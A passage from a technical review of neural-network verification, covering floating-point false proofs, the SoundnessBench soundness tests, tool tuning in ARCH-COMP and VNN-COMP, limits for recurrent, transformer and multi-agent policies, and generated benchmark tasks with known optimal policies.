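The training method does matter for predicting how well the tools would handle other agents. A network that imitates a smooth classical controller is copying a smooth function, whereas a reinforcement learning agent can learn any behaviour that earns reward, including abrupt changes of command that make bounds loose. The two reinforcement learning tasks were among the harder ones in 2026. No tool proved the docking property for the full initial set, and CORA took longer on the navigation controller with standard training than on any other instance. Two tasks are too few to show that the training method made them harder, especially as docking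 also has an unusual property.

The networks are also small, with at most a thousand neurons and twelve inputs each, but size alone is a poor measure of difficulty. Of the TD3 controllers that Verisig verified in the racing-car study, the two with 128 neurons per layer took an average of 81 minutes per piece, while the three with 64 took 119. Ivanov and colleagues explain that a large, smooth network can be easier to verify than a small, sensitive one. Tools that succeed on small networks may therefore handle some larger ones, but nobody can tell which from the number of neurons.

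### Rounding errors and false proofs

Most verifiers model a network as if it used exact real numbers, but the computer running it rounds after every operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In single precision, for example, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0 because the sum rounds to 100,000,000, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Two programs can therefore get slightly different scores from the same network and input.

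Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this effect to find counterexamples to properties that a complete verifier, MIPVerify, had reported as proved. The networks classified images, and the property was that small changes to an image leave its class the same. Their search had three steps:

1. Darken an image until MIPVerify only just reports it as robust.
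2. Use MIPVerify to find the permitted change that brings the image closest to a wrong class.
3. Make tiny random changes to the resulting image, of at most 0.0000002 per value at a time, until the real network puts it in the wrong class.

One study tested 32 images from each of two datasets on five implementations of the same network, for a total of 320 cases. In 82 of them, the search produced an image that contradicted the proof. The implementation with the largest rounding errors, a fast method for graphics processors, had such images in 32 of its 64 cases.

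This attack failed against CROWN, a looser verifier. CROWN verified 29 of the 32 original images from the simpler dataset but none of the darkened versions, because its bounds were too wide for such close cases. But when Jia and Rinard could also design the network, they obtained false proofs from all five implementations of CROWN's method.

These results concern image classifiers and inputs deliberately adjusted to the limit of what the verifier could prove. A controller that keeps 15 m more than the required distance is very unlikely to crash because of a rounding error in the seventh decimal place. Rounding matters more for agents that choose between a few fixed actions, since a tiny difference in the scores can switch the action from a full push left to a full push right.

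An obvious remedy is to verify a slightly stricter property than necessary. Jia and Rinard reject this as a guarantee, because a network can magnify a rounding error by any factor. They discuss three alternatives:

- Exact arithmetic in the verifier, which is probably too slow and also requires the deployed network to compute exactly.
- Bounds that allow for every possible rounding error. These are more practical, but they hold only for particular ways of running the network.
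- Restricting weights and intermediate values to multiples of fixed step sizes. The correct output is then a multiple of a known number, and rounding to the nearest multiple removes the error. Researchers know less about training such networks.

Some tools now account for rounding errors. PyRAT's developers state in the report by Kaulen and colleagues that the tool's bounds remain sound under floating-point arithmetic. When CORA finds a violation in a closed-loop task, it computes a reachable set around the violating run before reporting "falsified", rather than relying on an ordinary simulation.

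### Testing the verifiers

Verifiers can also contain ordinary programming errors, and a false proof can go unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample.

*SoundnessBench* (2024) tests for such errors with properties known to be false, so a verifier that reports "verified" for one of them must have made a mistake. Its 26 networks contain 206 deliberately planted counterexamples. The networks were trained to give wrong outputs at these inputs and correct, robust outputs almost everywhere else, so that the usual attacks would miss the counterexamples. The benchmark exposed bugs in three well-known tools, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

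The 2025 competition included a version of SoundnessBench in its regular track. It also included SAT ReLU, which turns 100 logic puzzles with known answers into networks, half with a counterexample and half without. The table shows how many incorrect results Kaulen and colleagues counted across the whole regular track, including reported violations without a valid counterexample. The right-hand column uses the second ranking's tolerance of 0.000001.

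| Tool | Incorrect results, strict rule | Incorrect results, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |

SobolBox relies on sampling, so its errors are expected. Under the strict rule, the other six tools produced seven errors in total and more than 11,000 correct results. This strongly supports the leading verifiers. α,β-CROWN made no errors, which suggests that its developers have fixed the bugs SoundnessBench revealed.

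The right-hand column is harder to interpret because the tolerant rule can count a correct proof as an error. Suppose a property requires an output below 0, and the output's true maximum is −0.0000005. A proof of the property is then correct, but if another tool reports an input that nearly violates it, the tolerant rule treats that input as a counterexample and the proof as wrong. Some of the additional errors may be of this kind.

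The strict count also misses any false proofs that nobody exposed. Kaulen and colleagues suggest judging the tools against known answers where possible. In the longer term, they would like verifiers to output a proof that a separate program can check. The user would then need to trust only the checker, which can be much simpler than the verifier. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) keeps SoundnessBench and adds a network with residual connections, which carry values past some of the layers.

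### Tools tuned to known tasks

ARCH-COMP allows extensive tuning. In 2026, JuliaReach's developers set its error tolerance to 0.000000001 for the pendulums and to 0.5 for docking. For the unicycle, they split the initial set into three parts by horizontal position and seven by heading, but didn't split it by the other two variables. The results don't show how the tool would perform on a new task with its default settings.

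Tuning is common in step-wise verification too. NNV's developers choose a different method for each benchmark, whereas NeuralSAT's developers say their tool needs no tuning. NeuralSAT's second place in 2025 is therefore better evidence of how the tool would perform for a new user.

The choice of instances also affects the results. In one image-classifier benchmark, the α,β-CROWN team removed every image for which an attack found a counterexample or a simple method found a proof. This makes the benchmark better at separating good tools, but the percentage a tool solves no longer estimates the percentage of ordinary problems it could solve.

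The competing teams also vote on which benchmarks enter the main ranking. In 2025, the vote excluded the only benchmark on stability, which just one tool could solve, though it still ran in the extended track. However, the teams know best which tasks are feasible, and a benchmark that almost no tool can read would provide little information about the rest of the tools.

Sasaki and colleagues defend keeping the same tasks, because a stable set lets researchers measure progress from year to year, and several of their tasks remain unsolved. Without the repeated tasks, nobody could have measured how much faster JuliaReach had become. But improvement on a fixed set can come from better algorithms or from better settings for those tasks, and the benchmark results alone don't show which.

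A competition could keep some tasks fixed and add new ones that developers have not seen. Kaulen and colleagues propose reducing tuning and creating benchmarks specifically for tracking progress. They also describe Relusplitter, a program that makes new instances from old ones, including some from ACAS Xu. It replaces neurons that are easy to analyse with neurons that are harder to analyse but together compute the same result.

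For example, if x lies between 1 and 3, then max(0, x) always equals x, and a verifier doesn't have to split it into cases. The formula

2 + max(0, x − 2) − max(0, 2 − x)

also equals x, but each of its two neurons is sometimes active and sometimes not. A verifier may now have to consider both cases for each. The correct verdict stays the same, so if it was known for the old instance, it is also known for the new one. Relusplitter can therefore show whether a tool copes with an unfamiliar network, but the property and the task remain the old ones.

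### Agents that the benchmarks leave out

Most tools check single decisions. In their 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues list 16 entries in a table of verification methods, and only three of them handle many steps. Two of those three give probabilistic guarantees. The survey also finds no standard multi-step benchmarks for reinforcement learning. ARCH-COMP partly fills this gap, but its networks are small and its controllers are mostly imitated.

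The survey also counts modern policy architectures and systems with several agents among the open challenges. Recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one decision to the next, appear in only two entries of the table. Their memory makes step-wise checks hard to interpret. Suppose the wall vehicle averages each new distance x with its memory m and moves by

u = max(0, 0.5 · (m + x)/2 − 1)

With a distance of x = 0.5 and a memory of m = 10, the vehicle moves 1.6 and hits the wall. But this combination may never occur, because the vehicle would have had to approach the wall very suddenly. To find out which memories can occur, a verifier has to follow the vehicle over many steps, so the problem becomes closed-loop even if the property concerns a single decision.

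Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, are even harder to verify because they multiply values that both depend on the input, and bounds on such products quickly become loose. The table lists α,β-CROWN as able to verify transformers, but not ready to do so for reinforcement learning. Designers have had to simplify transformers considerably for verification. The vision transformers in the 2025 competition had two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and they classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

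With several agents, the verifier has to check combinations of their actions. Five agents with five actions each have 5⁵ = 3,125 joint actions at every step. Dividing a platoon into pairs of neighbouring cars avoided this growth in combinations, but the method works only if each agent's safety depends on just a few others.

Tool developers can answer that simple agents have to come first and that many useful controllers are small. An engineer who controls a valve with a 100-neuron network can benefit from today's tools. But the benchmark results don't carry over to an agent that has a camera and a memory and operates among other agents.

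### A common format and generated tasks

The closed-loop file format that Sasaki and colleagues suggest would prevent misunderstandings about a task and make it easier to run a tool on many new tasks without adjusting it by hand. It would not help with a wrong model or an incomplete property, because a program can read these as easily as correct ones.

Ibrahim, Ouerdane and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning via Stochastic Converse Optimality*, generate new tasks whose best policy they know in advance. Designers normally specify a task's dynamics and costs without knowing its best policy. Ibrahim and colleagues first choose the lowest expected cost V(s) for each state s, then derive dynamics under which those values are correct.

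A small example without noise shows the method. Let the next state be s′ = f(s) + a, the cost of each step 1.5s² + a², and the discount factor 0.5. The designer wants the lowest total cost from state s to be V(s) = 2s², and has to find f. The lowest total cost must equal the cost of one step plus the discounted lowest cost from the next state, so

2s² = min over a of [1.5s² + a² + 0.5 · 2(f(s) + a)²]

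The best action is a = −f(s)/2, which makes the right-hand side 1.5s² + f(s)²/2. The two sides are equal if f(s)² = s², so the designer can choose f(s) = s. The best policy is then a = −s/2, which halves the state at every step.

With more variables, the corresponding equation does not determine the direction of f(s), so the generator can vary it from state to state to produce many nonlinear tasks. Gaussian noise only adds a constant to V and does not change the best policy.

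Ibrahim and colleagues use these tasks to measure how far a trained agent falls short of the best possible one. Ordinary benchmarks can only compare agents with each other, so even the top-scoring agent might be far from the best possible. A steady supply of new tasks would also make it harder to tune an algorithm to a fixed set.

For verification, the method could provide closed-loop tasks whose correct verdicts are known, as SoundnessBench does for single decisions. In the example, a state that starts between −4 and 4 always stays in that range under the best policy. A small ReLU network can represent this policy exactly, so a verifier that reported a violation would be wrong. A trained network would only approximate the policy, so the correct verdict would again be unknown.

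The policy with the lowest cost may still be unsafe, because it may cause a harm that the designer left out of the cost. Gaussian noise is also unbounded, so at every step there is some chance that the state leaves any bounded range. In the noisy tasks, a verifier could therefore only bound the probability of leaving a safe range, not prove that it never happens.
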